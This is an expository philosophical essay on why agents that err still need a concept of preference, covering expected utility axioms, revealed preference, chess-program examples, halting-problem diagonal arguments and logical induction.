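# Why agents that are not perfectly rational still need a concept of preference

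## The question and the notions it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it cares about and what it believes. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The theory's basic notion is preference, which is a comparison of options or outcomes as better or worse by the agent's own standards. Decision theorists have mostly studied agents that never make mistakes. Such an agent always takes the option it prefers, so an observer who saw enough of its choices could write down its preferences, and the word "preference" would add little to the record of those choices. But people make mistakes. They misread a contract, run out of time, or press the wrong button even though they know what they want. What such an agent does can differ from what it prefers, which raises the questions of what its preference consists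 in and whether theorists need the notion at all.

### An exchange about a word

The question came up in this form around the end of 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum concerned with rationality and AI. It arose in the comments on Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), a short post about what it means to assign weights to possible worlds. Dai leaned towards the answer that the weights measure how much one cares about each world. That makes part of probability theory a matter of values, and the commenters were soon arguing about values. One doubted that there could be arguments about what to prefer, since preferences seemed to be "a sort of unmoved mover", the starting point of reasoning about action. Dai replied that he did not know what many of his own preferences should be, and that he saw no way to find out except by listening to arguments.

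The doubter wanted to reserve the word "preference" for rational agents. A designed agent could keep its preferences in one component and its memory and planning in others, so an engineer could change the preferences and hold the rest constant. Nobody can do that with a human, whose decisions also depend on hunger, tiredness and pleasant memories of the night before. The doubter therefore thought it better to speak of human morals, habits or biases.

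Vladimir Nesov, another participant, disagreed. He wrote that a rational agent is an "impossible construct" that irrational agents aspire to be, and that what they want to become need not match what they appear to strive for. When pressed, he qualified this: really rational agents might exist, but not if their preferences are "powerful enough", as human preferences may well be. He thought the AI that humans might one day build to act on their values would also be "godlike but still, strictly speaking, irrational". Both humans and this AI would still need the concept of preference, whatever they tried to do. He supported this with a comparison to computer programs, whose code determines whether they ever halt even when nobody can work out the answer. An agent's preference could likewise be fixed even if the agent doesn't know everything it implies, so he treated moral argument as a way of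 finding out what a preference implies, not as a reason to change it.

The dispute with Nesov is about more than terminology, though it can look like a difference in wording. The doubter at one point told Dai that the two of them seemed to agree and merely used different terms. It matters little whether one calls a person's ends "preferences" or "morals". Nesov claims that something about an erring agent determines whether its own choices count as better or worse, and a list of the agent's habits doesn't include it.

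### Preference, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to some agent, so "Ana prefers the mountains" does not mean that the mountains are better in general. It is comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, whereas words like "good" or "desired" apply to one thing at a time. An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if it ranks A above B. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if it ranks them as equally good. It weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent. A preference relation is the collection of all such comparisons over some set of alternatives.

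Suppose that Ana has a free week and that it can go in three ways. She can spend it in the mountains, on the coast or at home, and she prefers them in that order. Most real choices are between chances of outcomes, so decision theorists have her rank lotteries too, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They then place four conditions on her ranking, the expected utility axioms. For any lotteries P, Q and R:

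- Completeness: P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P, or both. She can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between Q and a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise.
- Independence: if P ≽ Q, then a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise is at least as good as one that yields Q with probability p and R otherwise.

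The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* restates a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. If Ana's preferences meet the axioms, then there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she weakly prefers lottery P to lottery Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ). V(P) is the expected utility of P, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

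We can find her utilities by setting the mountains at 1 and home at 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between those two that she finds exactly as good as the coast for certain. If that gamble is a 60 per cent chance of the mountains and a 40 per cent chance of home, the coast has utility 0.6. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the mountains, 30 per cent of the coast and 20 per cent of home then has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68, so she prefers it to a certain week on the coast. A fair coin toss between the mountains and home has an expected utility of only 0.5, so she prefers the coast to the coin toss. Independence means that a possible rail strike does not change this last preference. If there is an even chance that a strike keeps her at home whatever she picks, the expected utility of choosing the coast falls to 0.3 and that of the coin toss to 0.25, so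 she still prefers the coast.

The scale is arbitrary. Utilities of 20, 16 and 10 would represent the same preferences as 1, 0.6 and 0, because they rank the lotteries in the same way. Schwarz observes in *Three kinds of preference* that economists usually take preference as the more basic notion, and read the principle that a rational agent prefers whatever has the higher expected utility as an implicit definition of the agent's utilities. On that reading, Ana's 0.6 summarises her rankings, including any she made carelessly, and cannot correct them. I will use "objective function" for a different kind of utility function, one that expresses what an agent cares about and that its actual choices may fail to maximise. A lot of confusion about whether agents "have" utility functions comes from conflating the two.

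The axioms are a serious candidate for a standard of coherent preference, but they are contested. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she regards as an improvement. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that the argument needs two assumptions that one could deny. One is that stamps and money combine into a single object of preference, and the other is that every preferred exchange remains worth some loss of money however much she has already paid. Completeness has weaker support. The encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality describes it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of reason. A whole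 family of rival theories drops independence to accommodate the way people respond to risk.

### Perfect rationality, part by part

An agent can be perfectly rational while ignorant of plain facts about the world, provided that it always chooses what maximises expected utility given what it knows. This is less demanding than economists' classic picture, in which the agent knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem the choice presents. If Ana takes the lottery worth 0.68 and ends up at home, she has had bad luck but made no mistake, and her choice still matches her preference.

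Perfect rationality in this sense has four parts, and an agent can lack any of them. The first is coherent preferences, which for most decision theorists means preferences that meet the four axioms. The second is coherent beliefs, so if Ana thinks rain in the mountains is 70 per cent likely that week, she must think a dry week there is 30 per cent likely. The third is faultless execution, so an agent that has worked out which train to book always books that train. The fourth is logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from one's beliefs.

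Logical omniscience is the strangest of these. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised the difficulty in 1967 with an example about π. Suppose someone offers Ana a small prize if a certain very remote digit of π is a 7. She would naturally put the chance at one in ten. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a logically omniscient agent would give the statement a probability of either 1 or 0. To comply with the theory, Ana would have to compute the digit, which Savage pointed out would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He wrote that some departures from the theory are "inevitable, and some even laudable". In the formal theory, coherent beliefs require logical omniscience, because the laws of probability assign 1 to every logical truth. But an actual agent can easily be coherent without being omniscient, since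 Ana's probabilities can fit together across everything she has thought about even if she has never thought of some theorem that bears on her choice.

Idealisation therefore comes in degrees. If Ana had a month to think instead of an evening, slept well, and were no longer reluctant to admit that last year's trip was a waste of money, she would choose better but still be unable to compute the digit. A machine that never tires and calculates a billion times faster could compute that digit but not some more distant one, since any limit on time and memory leaves some digits out of reach. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a primer on the subject, equates the ideal agent with the perfectly rational one. This is convenient for stating theorems, but it makes it easy to confuse "free of human failings" with "free of all failings". An agent can be idealised, in that we imagine it without haste, bias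 or ignorance, and still be finite, with limited time, memory and computation. Nesov's "godlike" AI is an agent of this sort.

### The argument for keeping the concept

Nesov did not set his remarks out as a deduction. Filled in, they come to something like this:

1. In an agent that can err, what it chooses and what it prefers can differ.
2. Every finite agent with rich enough preferences errs.
3. Rationality alone does not fix what counts as an error or an improvement.
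4. So an account of such agents needs a concept of preference distinct both from their choices and from the standards of rationality.

The opening premise is that agents sometimes err when they choose. Suppose Ana means to book a trip to the mountains but clicks on the coast. An observer who identified preference with choice would have to record that she preferred the coast. But calling her click an error already assumes that it fell short of something, and a critic who wants to get rid of preference will want to get rid of that assumption too. The premise therefore persuades only those who think the click was a mistake and not just an event. Nearly everyone thinks so about clicks, but it is less clear for a choice of career.

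The claim about finite agents extends the argument from human beings to superintelligent machines. Without it, one could regard preference as useful for describing confused agents but unnecessary once agents become good enough at getting what they want. The qualification "rich enough" matters because an agent with a very simple preference may not make mistakes. A thermostat, if one is willing to say that it prefers 20 degrees, may well act correctly every time by that standard, and Nesov's opponent pointed out that a designer could choose a preference simple enough for the agent to reason about completely. The premise is about agents whose preferences apply to a wide and open-ended range of situations, and it needs an explanation of how wide that range must be.

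The axioms of rationality do not determine which outcomes an agent should prefer. Suppose Ben ranks Ana's three outcomes in the reverse order, with home first, then the coast, then the mountains. His preferences can satisfy all four axioms just as hers do. Booking the mountains is right for her and a mistake for him, but no axiom distinguishes the two cases. When preferences are circular, transitivity requires a repair but does not determine which one. Someone with the stamp collector's preferences could reverse any one of the three comparisons, and each reversal would give a transitive ranking with a different stamp on top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a parallel in arithmetic to separate describing a performance from evaluating it. To describe how people add, one has to presume that they are trying to add and not, say, to write numerals side by side. A child who looks at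 2 and 3 and writes 23 has made a mistake if she was trying to add, but not if she was trying to write the numerals side by side.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also requires that we have some use for talking about errors and improvements in such agents. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour might not. The conclusion does not imply that the preference is complete or obeys the axioms, and it gives no method for finding out what the preference is.

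Much of the resistance to the argument starts there. An erring agent may have no determinate preference for its choices to fall short of. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, another LessWrong post, describes a person as two agents with different ends, a master and a slave, and raises the question of whether to extract the slave's preferences, those of the pair taken as a single individual, or some compromise between the two. This question may have no right answer. Gaps in a preference raise the same worry. Sometimes a person cannot rank two options because they have not thought enough, and reflection would lead to only one ranking. But a gap may also have several possible resolutions, or none, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Nesov's comparison with a program, whose code fully determines its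 behaviour, fits only the first kind of gap.

The preference may also be determinate but impossible for anyone to discover. Nesov accepts much of this, since he thinks an agent may never know everything about its own preference. A critic can fairly ask what use a standard is if nobody, including the agent, can consult it, and how to distinguish an agent that serves a hidden preference badly from one that serves a different preference well.

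The remaining objection is that we can speak of habits, morals and biases instead of preferences. This is attractive because psychologists can study habits without first deciding what anyone truly prefers. Biases fit the proposal less well, because a bias is a departure from some standard.

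## Preference as choice, as comparison and as standard

People in this debate mean at least three different things by "preference", and whether an agent's choices can differ from its preferences depends on which they mean. The difference shows up in chess programs, most of which choose a move by looking some number of moves ahead, estimating how good the resulting positions are, and working back to the move that leads to the best position they can force. Suppose a program can capture a pawn or retreat its king. With one second to search, it looks four moves ahead, finds that the capture leaves it a pawn up, and captures. With a minute to search in the same position, it looks ten moves ahead, finds that the capture loses its queen on the seventh move, and retreats the king. Whether its preference has changed or it has served the same preference better depends on what "preference" means.

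### The three notions

If preference is understood as choice, "the program prefers the capture to the retreat" means that it chooses the capture when both are available. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this definition in 1938 so that economists would not have to rely on mental states they cannot observe. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the idea, known as revealed preference theory, still has defenders.

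The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman sets out the mathematics behind it in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Call any set of options on offer a menu, and suppose that the agent faces each menu repeatedly, so that it may pick more than one option from it over time. The weak axiom of revealed preference then requires the following: if the agent ever picks x from a menu that includes y, it never picks y from a menu that includes x without also picking x from that menu. Write xRy if there is some menu containing both from which the agent picks x. For an agent that satisfies the axiom, R has the formal properties of weak preference:

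- R is complete. Offered only x and y, the agent picks at least one of them, so xRy or yRx.
- R is transitive. Suppose that xRy and yRz, and offer the agent all three options. If it picks z, the axiom requires it to pick y as well, and if it picks y, the axiom requires it to pick x as well. So it picks x whatever else it picks, and since z was on the menu, xRz.
- From any menu, the agent picks exactly the options that R ranks highest. If it picks x, then xRy for every y on the menu, by definition. Conversely, if x ranks highest, the agent must pick some z, and because xRz the axiom requires it to pick x too.

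An observer can construct a complete ranking from an agent's consistent choices without looking inside the agent. The proof that this is possible uses choices from every menu of two or three options. Nobody ever observes that many, so some defenders define preference by what the agent would choose if it faced the menu. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) adopts such a definition for designing AI agents that do not resist being shut down. An agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose stochastically, sometimes picking X and sometimes Y. This definition suits the project because the designer cares only about what the agent does. Thornley cites Savage among the sources for the behavioural notion, but does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour.

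Hausman defends preference as comparison. He takes a preference to be a mental ranking that covers everything the agent considers relevant and that produces choices only in combination with beliefs and constraints. We might ordinarily say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. In Hausman's sense she preferred to stay at home, since the promise was one of the things she weighed. Her ranking need not be wise or well informed. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the more general view that preferences are not just summaries of behaviour but are real in the same way as electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly.

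Nesov uses "preference" to mean an agent's own standard for which of its choices are better or worse, whether or not the agent knows that standard or acts on it. The definition does not require the standard to be what the agent would want after ideal reflection, though some people equate the two. Bonnie's ranking could itself be wrong by this standard, for instance if she has misjudged how much she cares about keeping promises.

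### Why they coincide in a perfectly rational agent

Suppose an agent's standard assigns a utility to every outcome. These utilities and the agent's beliefs determine the expected utility of each option. A perfectly rational agent draws every consequence of what it believes and cares about, so it ranks the options by their expected utility, and its comparison agrees with its standard. It also carries out its decisions without error, so it chooses a top-ranked option. Its choices then satisfy the weak axiom, and an observer who knows what the agent believes about each option can recover the ranking from enough choices, so all three notions of preference give the same ranking.

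The step from standard to comparison tacitly assumes that the agent has access to what it cares about. With that access, a logically omniscient agent can work out everything that follows from it. But if its standard depended on a fact about itself that it did not know, logic alone could not bring its ranking into line with that standard. Nesov's picture, in which the preference is already implicit in the agent, makes the assumption natural but does not prove it.

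### How imperfections separate them

An agent with a false belief can choose an option that it does not prefer in the other two senses, as comparison or as standard. If the chess program sees the board through a camera that misses an enemy bishop guarding the pawn, it may capture the pawn and lose its knight. It has then chosen a line that loses a knight over a safe retreat, but it does not rank losing a knight above safety, and losing one is no better by the standard of winning. In Hausman's example, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could still have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. Romeo and the program may both have reasoned well and chosen the best option given what they believed.

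In a slip, the agent's beliefs are right but its action goes wrong. The program decides to retreat the king, and the robot arm that moves the pieces puts the king down one square too far. The move on the board again differs from both the program's ranking and its standard. A defender of preference as choice can reply that a slip is not a choice. That is plausible, but to tell choices from movements she has to ask what the agent was trying to do, and Samuelson wanted to avoid such questions.

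With limited search, by contrast, choice and comparison agree. Given one second to search, the program represents the board correctly, ranks the capture above the retreat, and plays the capture. If its standard is winning, both the ranking and the move are mistaken. The program has the position and the rules, which together imply that the capture loses the queen against good play, but it has not had time to work this out.

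Framing is a problem for all three notions. Suppose the program examines moves in the order in which they appear on a list, and plays the best one it has found when its time runs out. If someone reorders the list, the program may play a different move from the same position. An onlooker who ignores the order sees the program pick both moves from the same menu. The weak axiom allows that, but R then ranks the two moves as equally good, although the program is not indifferent between them. The program's own ranking also changes with the order. The order is irrelevant to winning, so at least one of the two moves is a mistake unless they are equally good. Hausman concedes that economists' usual assumption, that preferences do not depend on framing, is hardly tenable even as an extreme idealisation.

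Treating "the capture when it comes first on the list" and "the capture when it comes last" as different options would remove the apparent tie, but redescribing options this way can make any preferences look consistent. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If x when the alternative is y is a different option from x when the alternative is z, Jack's preferences are no longer circular. To prevent this, a theorist has to say which differences between options it is rational to care about, as the philosopher John Broome proposes, and we can't determine that from Jack's choices.

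### Has the program's preference changed?

If preference is choice, then the program's preference did change, from the capture after one second to the retreat after a minute. Thornley's definition also implies that if the length of the search varied unpredictably with how busy the computer was, the program would lack a preference between the two moves, because it would sometimes play one and sometimes the other.

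This answer is clear, but it leaves no way to describe the second move as an improvement. The retreat makes winning more likely, but on this account we can't say that the program prefers winning, because a chess player chooses only between moves, never between winning and losing. The result also depends on its opponent. Hausman raises the same difficulty for game theory with a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. To predict what he will do, a game theorist needs to know whether he would rather she accept or refuse, which is a choice only Elizabeth makes.

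If preference is comparison, the answer depends on what the program is comparing. Its ranking of the two moves changed, but it still ranked a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. In a similar case from Hausman, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee until she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli. One could say that what she read changed her preference, or that it showed her she had been mistaken about which alternatives her unchanged preference ranked. Hausman allows both descriptions and points out that her choice is open to rational criticism under either.

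This answer requires the program to rank results, which it may not do. Hausman has human beings in mind, and grants that one may want to make different claims about the preferences of machines. A simple program may compare positions only by adding up the values of the pieces, with nothing in it that represents winning unless its search reaches checkmate. If so, after one second of search it had ranked the moves correctly by the only comparison it was making.

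If preference is a standard, and the standard is winning, then the program satisfied the same preference better the second time. The retreat was the better move even while the program ranked the capture first. Most chess players would say this, but something has to establish that winning is the program's standard. The capture alone can't, since a program whose standard was taking pawns would have made the same move. For a chess program, we can appeal to the rules of the game and the designer's intentions. We have no comparable specification for a person, so inferring a person's standard from faulty choices requires assumptions about the faults.

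### The case for preference as choice

Preference as choice is attractive mainly because it is the only one of the three notions that requires no theory of what goes on inside the agent. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after long deliberation. Researchers also apply decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory of consistent choice covers all of these cases, however each choice comes about. Preference as choice is also enough for many practical purposes. An opponent who wants to predict what the program will play with one second on its clock needs only a record of its one-second moves.

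Thoma also denies that treating preferences as mental states explains choices any better than treating them as patterns of choice. Suppose she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting. To represent this as consistent, a decision theorist has to describe the options in detail, such as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea on the day of a meeting". People rarely form attitudes towards options that specific. Simpler attitudes explain her behaviour: she likes the taste of coffee, and on the second day she wants to stay calm. A decision-theoretic model may help someone discover these attitudes, but it can do so just as well if its "preferences" are only patterns of choice.

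One objection is that if preferring coffee just means choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes a view of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject. On the alternative view, an explanation can unify by showing how one choice fits a wider pattern, without naming the cause of that choice.

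Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that these advantages do not favour choice over comparison. Functionalism identifies a preference as whatever plays a certain causal role in the agent, and stays neutral about what plays it. It applies just as widely, and it makes claims that a summary of behaviour does not. If we had only observed Thoma on days without meetings, "she always takes coffee over tea" would summarise our observations perfectly, but it would be false as a claim about what produces her choices, and it would mislead us on the morning of her next meeting. In the same way, the program's one-second games would mislead us about how it plays with a minute.

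The more serious difficulty is that choices reveal preferences only given beliefs. This holds for hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. Nobody can predict which he would press without knowing what he believes the buttons do. Hausman also rejects the defence that "preference" is economists' technical term for a pattern of choice, because they do not use it that way. When Donald Trump defeated Hillary Clinton, who had proposed closing private prisons, shares in private prisons rose sharply. Economists explain this by what investors believed and by their preference for higher returns, and investors cannot simply choose a higher return.

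Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that preference is still choice, but between options described consistently with what the agent believes about them. Beliefs are needed only to describe the options. This works well for the chess program. After one second, it chose "a capture that wins a pawn" over "a retreat that keeps the game level". After a minute, it chose "a retreat that keeps the game level" over "a capture that loses the queen". These choices are consistent, so the program's preferences no longer seem to change.

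Hausman objects that on this proposal one can no longer observe choices without information about beliefs. Beck criticises Thoma's rule for describing options, which is to include a perceived feature whenever its presence or absence would affect the agent's choice. The features that affect an agent's choice are the ones its preferences respond to, so Beck concludes that the rule tacitly relies on information about preferences. I think Hausman is right that Thoma's defence gives up Samuelson's original aim. It may still be a reasonable account of what economists do, since they often work with models in which agents' beliefs are correct.

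But her redescription also brings back the gap that preference as choice seemed to rule out. The program chose a capture that wins a pawn, but no such move was on the board. The capture it made loses the queen, and judging by its later choice, it ranks that below the retreat. A behaviourist who accepts Thoma's proposal can therefore say that the first move turned out worse by the program's own preferences, but not that the program's choices are mistaken when they are consistent and made with every consequence in view.

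The first premise of the argument for keeping the concept of preference requires only that an agent can choose an option that is worse, by its own standard, than another it could have chosen. If preference is the same thing as choice, with the options described as an onlooker sees them, this is impossible by definition. If preference is the agent's ranking of its options at the time, slips satisfy the premise, but the one-second search does not, because the program played the move it ranked highest. The search counts as an error only by a standard that the program's ranking can also fail to meet. The program need not represent that standard to itself.

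## Why finite agents fall short of perfect rationality, however capable

Nesov denied that an agent could become powerful enough to make no mistakes. Becoming more powerful would help an agent avoid mistakes like the chess program's, which can be blamed on haste. The program made the capture when it had one second but retreated the king when it had a minute, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. Nesov's comparison with computer programs draws on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem, and it also yields a proof that agents with certain preferences must make mistakes.

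### Betting on programs

Some computer programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run for ever. A program that counts upwards until it reaches a number divisible by both 6 and 35 halts at 210. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742.

Suppose that someone shows an agent the code of a program, and that the agent may bet either that the program halts or that it never does. A right bet pays 1. A wrong bet pays nothing, and neither does failing to bet. The agent cares only about the payment. Its preference fits in one sentence, and for every program exactly one of the two bets is better. Suppose also that the agent is computable, meaning that some program A makes the same bets as the agent. To show that A cannot always choose the better bet,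 we construct a program D that does the following:

1. D obtains a copy of its own code, which any program can do by a standard technique.
2. D runs A on that code and waits for A's bet.
3. If A bets that D halts, D enters an endless loop. If A bets that D never halts, D halts.

Both bets lose. If A never bets, D waits forever, so a bet that D never halts would have won. In every case, A gets nothing when it could have had 1.

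Adding the right answer for D to the agent's code does not solve the problem, because the repaired agent is a different program and a different D defeats it. If an agent lost only finitely many of these bets, a designer could add all the missing answers and get an agent that never lost, which the proof rules out. So every computable agent loses infinitely many of them. Letting A toss coins does not help much either. If A always settles on a bet after a limited number of tosses, D can calculate which bet A is more likely to make and do the opposite, so A wins at most half the time.

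The same reasoning works with a deadline. Without one, some of these bets could never pay out, since no amount of waiting confirms that a program will run forever. Suppose the agent has an hour to bet on whether a program will stop within a day on the same computer. D runs a copy of the agent for that hour. If the agent bets that D will stop in time, D idles until the day is over. Otherwise, D stops at once. The agent loses either way, and anyone who waits a day can see that it lost. A faster computer makes no difference, because D runs on it too.

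### How rich the preference has to be

Nesov and his opponent agreed that the halting problem does not affect every preference. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses might prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so the program can examine every possible game on an ordinary computer and always choose a best move according to that preference.

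Chess is harder, though it too is finite. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, estimates that perfect play would take roughly 10^60 steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. Computer scientists have also proved that no method can play perfectly on boards of arbitrary size in time polynomial in the size of the board. Aaronson acknowledges that such results do not strictly imply anything about the ordinary board, where the number of steps is a fixed constant, but he thinks they usually explain what is hard in practice. An agent therefore falls short at chess because it lacks time, whereas in the halting bets even unlimited time would not be enough.

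For any single program, either an agent that always bets "halts" or one that always bets "never" is right. The proof works only if the agent can face any program, including programs that contain a copy of the agent. So a preference is "rich enough" for the second premise if it applies to so many different situations that no single method picks the better option in all of them. For agents with limited time, only methods fast enough to use count.

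Ordinary human preferences may well meet this condition. For example, a hospital manager may want ventilators whose control software never freezes. If suppliers could offer her any software, there would be no general method for deciding which to buy. In practice, she can insist on software that engineers know how to check, and no supplier will send her D. Most of the choices real agents face may be similarly manageable, but the premise requires only that they make some errors, and an agent whose opponents can study or copy it has no guarantee that its choices will be manageable.

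### Whether ignorance of a computation is a mistake

A critic can accept the proof and still deny that losing a bet on D is irrational. Ana made no mistake when she took a good lottery and ended up at home, and A may seem to have been unlucky in the same way.

The reply depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates them with a computer running a known program. We might be unsure what it will output because someone chose its input by tossing a coin we didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell us how the coin landed. Or we might know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. Thinking is enough to resolve this second kind of uncertainty, so a person who is still unsure has not drawn every consequence of what she already believes. A's uncertainty about D is of the second kind, since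 A has D's code. It counts as a failure of rationality only if rationality includes logical omniscience.

The laws of probability impose that requirement because a statement must be at least as probable as any other that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

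In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking responded to Savage's example of the remote digit by observing that the problem is entirely general. He proposed weakening the law. One way to do this is to require the agent to respect an implication only once it has proved it, so Ana could bet without computing the digit. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't settle what probability she should give before she has a proof. If she knows nothing about the digit, 10 per cent seems right for any particular value and 99 per cent seems absurd, yet she has proved nothing that rules out either.

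The usual argument for coherent probabilities makes the requirement look even stranger. It relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ana pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If the bookmaker has computed the digit and knows that it is a 3, she is certain to lose. A bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so the agent is safe from all bookmakers only if it knows every logical fact. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling this standard implausibly strong.

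No computable agent can meet the standard, as a variation on D shows. Suppose a computable agent A gives a probability to every statement of the form "this program outputs 0". Let D look up A's probability that D itself outputs 0, then output 0 if that probability is below one half and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so its output follows by routine calculation from its code, and a coherent agent would be certain of it. But A gives output 0 a probability below one half when D outputs 0, and at least one half when D outputs 1. So A is incoherent, provided it accepts the basic facts about how programs run. A could avoid incoherence by having no probability for some statements, but it might still have to bet on them.

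Logical omniscience is also too demanding as an account of what people mean by "should have known better." Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but cannot quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson explains this by saying that knowing an answer often means having a fast method for a whole family of questions. There is a fast method for multiplying, but nobody knows one for factoring. The same question can belong to more than one family. It is hard to tell whether 432,150 is prime if we treat it as an arbitrary large number, but easy once we notice that it ends in 0. We would blame someone for missing the 0, but not for failing to factor a thousand-digit number.

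This difference matters more for blame than for the second premise. A bet on D pays less than the other bet would have paid, even if the agent could not have done better. By the agent's own preference for being paid, it chose the worse option.

### What logical induction achieves

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard of good reasoning about logical facts that a computer could meet. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. They treat each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone may trade shares in it with the reasoner at 50 cents each, and each share pays a dollar if the statement is true.

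A trader is a method for placing orders in response to these prices. It exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings, given what the prover has established so far, grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no tractable trader exploits. The bookmaker who looked up one digit of π does not exploit Ana in this sense, because his profit is limited, but a trader that kept profiting from a pattern in her mistakes would be exploiting her.

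Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable reasoners meet this standard and derive many consequences from it. The probability that such a reasoner assigns to each statement settles down over time, because if it kept swinging between low and high values, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These limiting probabilities are coherent. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner's probability that a late digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent.

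The reasoner also makes progress in predicting whether programs halt. If every program on an efficiently generated list halts, the reasoner's probability on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs take far too long to run. If none of the programs on such a list halts, it learns to stop expecting them to halt within any number of steps given by a computable formula. It can also form sensible beliefs about programs like the second D, which outputs 0 exactly when the reasoner's own probability for that output is below one half. Given a series of such programs, one per day, its probabilities that they output 0 approach one half.

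These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no useful bounds on how long it takes. They prove that a logical inductor still meets their standard if we set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, because the standard ignores any finite number of bad days. The standard therefore guarantees nothing to an agent that has to choose on that day. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit, which no agent reaches. Even in the limit, it gives a positive probability of halting to some programs that never halt, because the prover's axioms are too weak to prove that they don't. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about.

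Some finite agents would count as rational under a weaker standard, such as logical induction or bounded optimality (running the best-performing program the machine can run). But they would still lose bets on programs like D, and so would sometimes choose options that are worse by their own preferences.

### The coherence argument

A more practical objection is that, although no agent is perfectly rational, capable agents come so close that the difference no longer matters. Someone playing against a very strong chess program gains little by distinguishing the best move from the one it plays. If superintelligent agents were this close to perfect in everything they did, we could go back to inferring their preferences directly from their choices.

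The usual reason for expecting this is the coherence argument. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, an essay critical of the argument, states it in three steps:

1. Agents that do not maximise utility according to coherent preferences are vulnerable to dominated strategies.
2. Superintelligent agents are unlikely to pursue dominated strategies.
3. So superintelligent agents will have coherent preferences, or something close to them.

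A dominated strategy is a plan that leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed. The stamp collector followed one when she paid 30 cents in trades that ended with the stamp she started with, since she could have kept both the stamp and the money. A sufficiently intelligent collector would notice the pattern and stop.

The argument is quite persuasive about circular preferences, but it supports the objection less than it might seem to. A perfectly coherent agent maximises some utility function, but that function may differ from its objective function, which expresses what it cares about. Suppose Ana misremembers a dull week on the coast as the best of her life, and so always chooses the coast. Her choices are consistent, so nobody can pump money out of her, but they are still mistaken if what she cares about is how the week will go.

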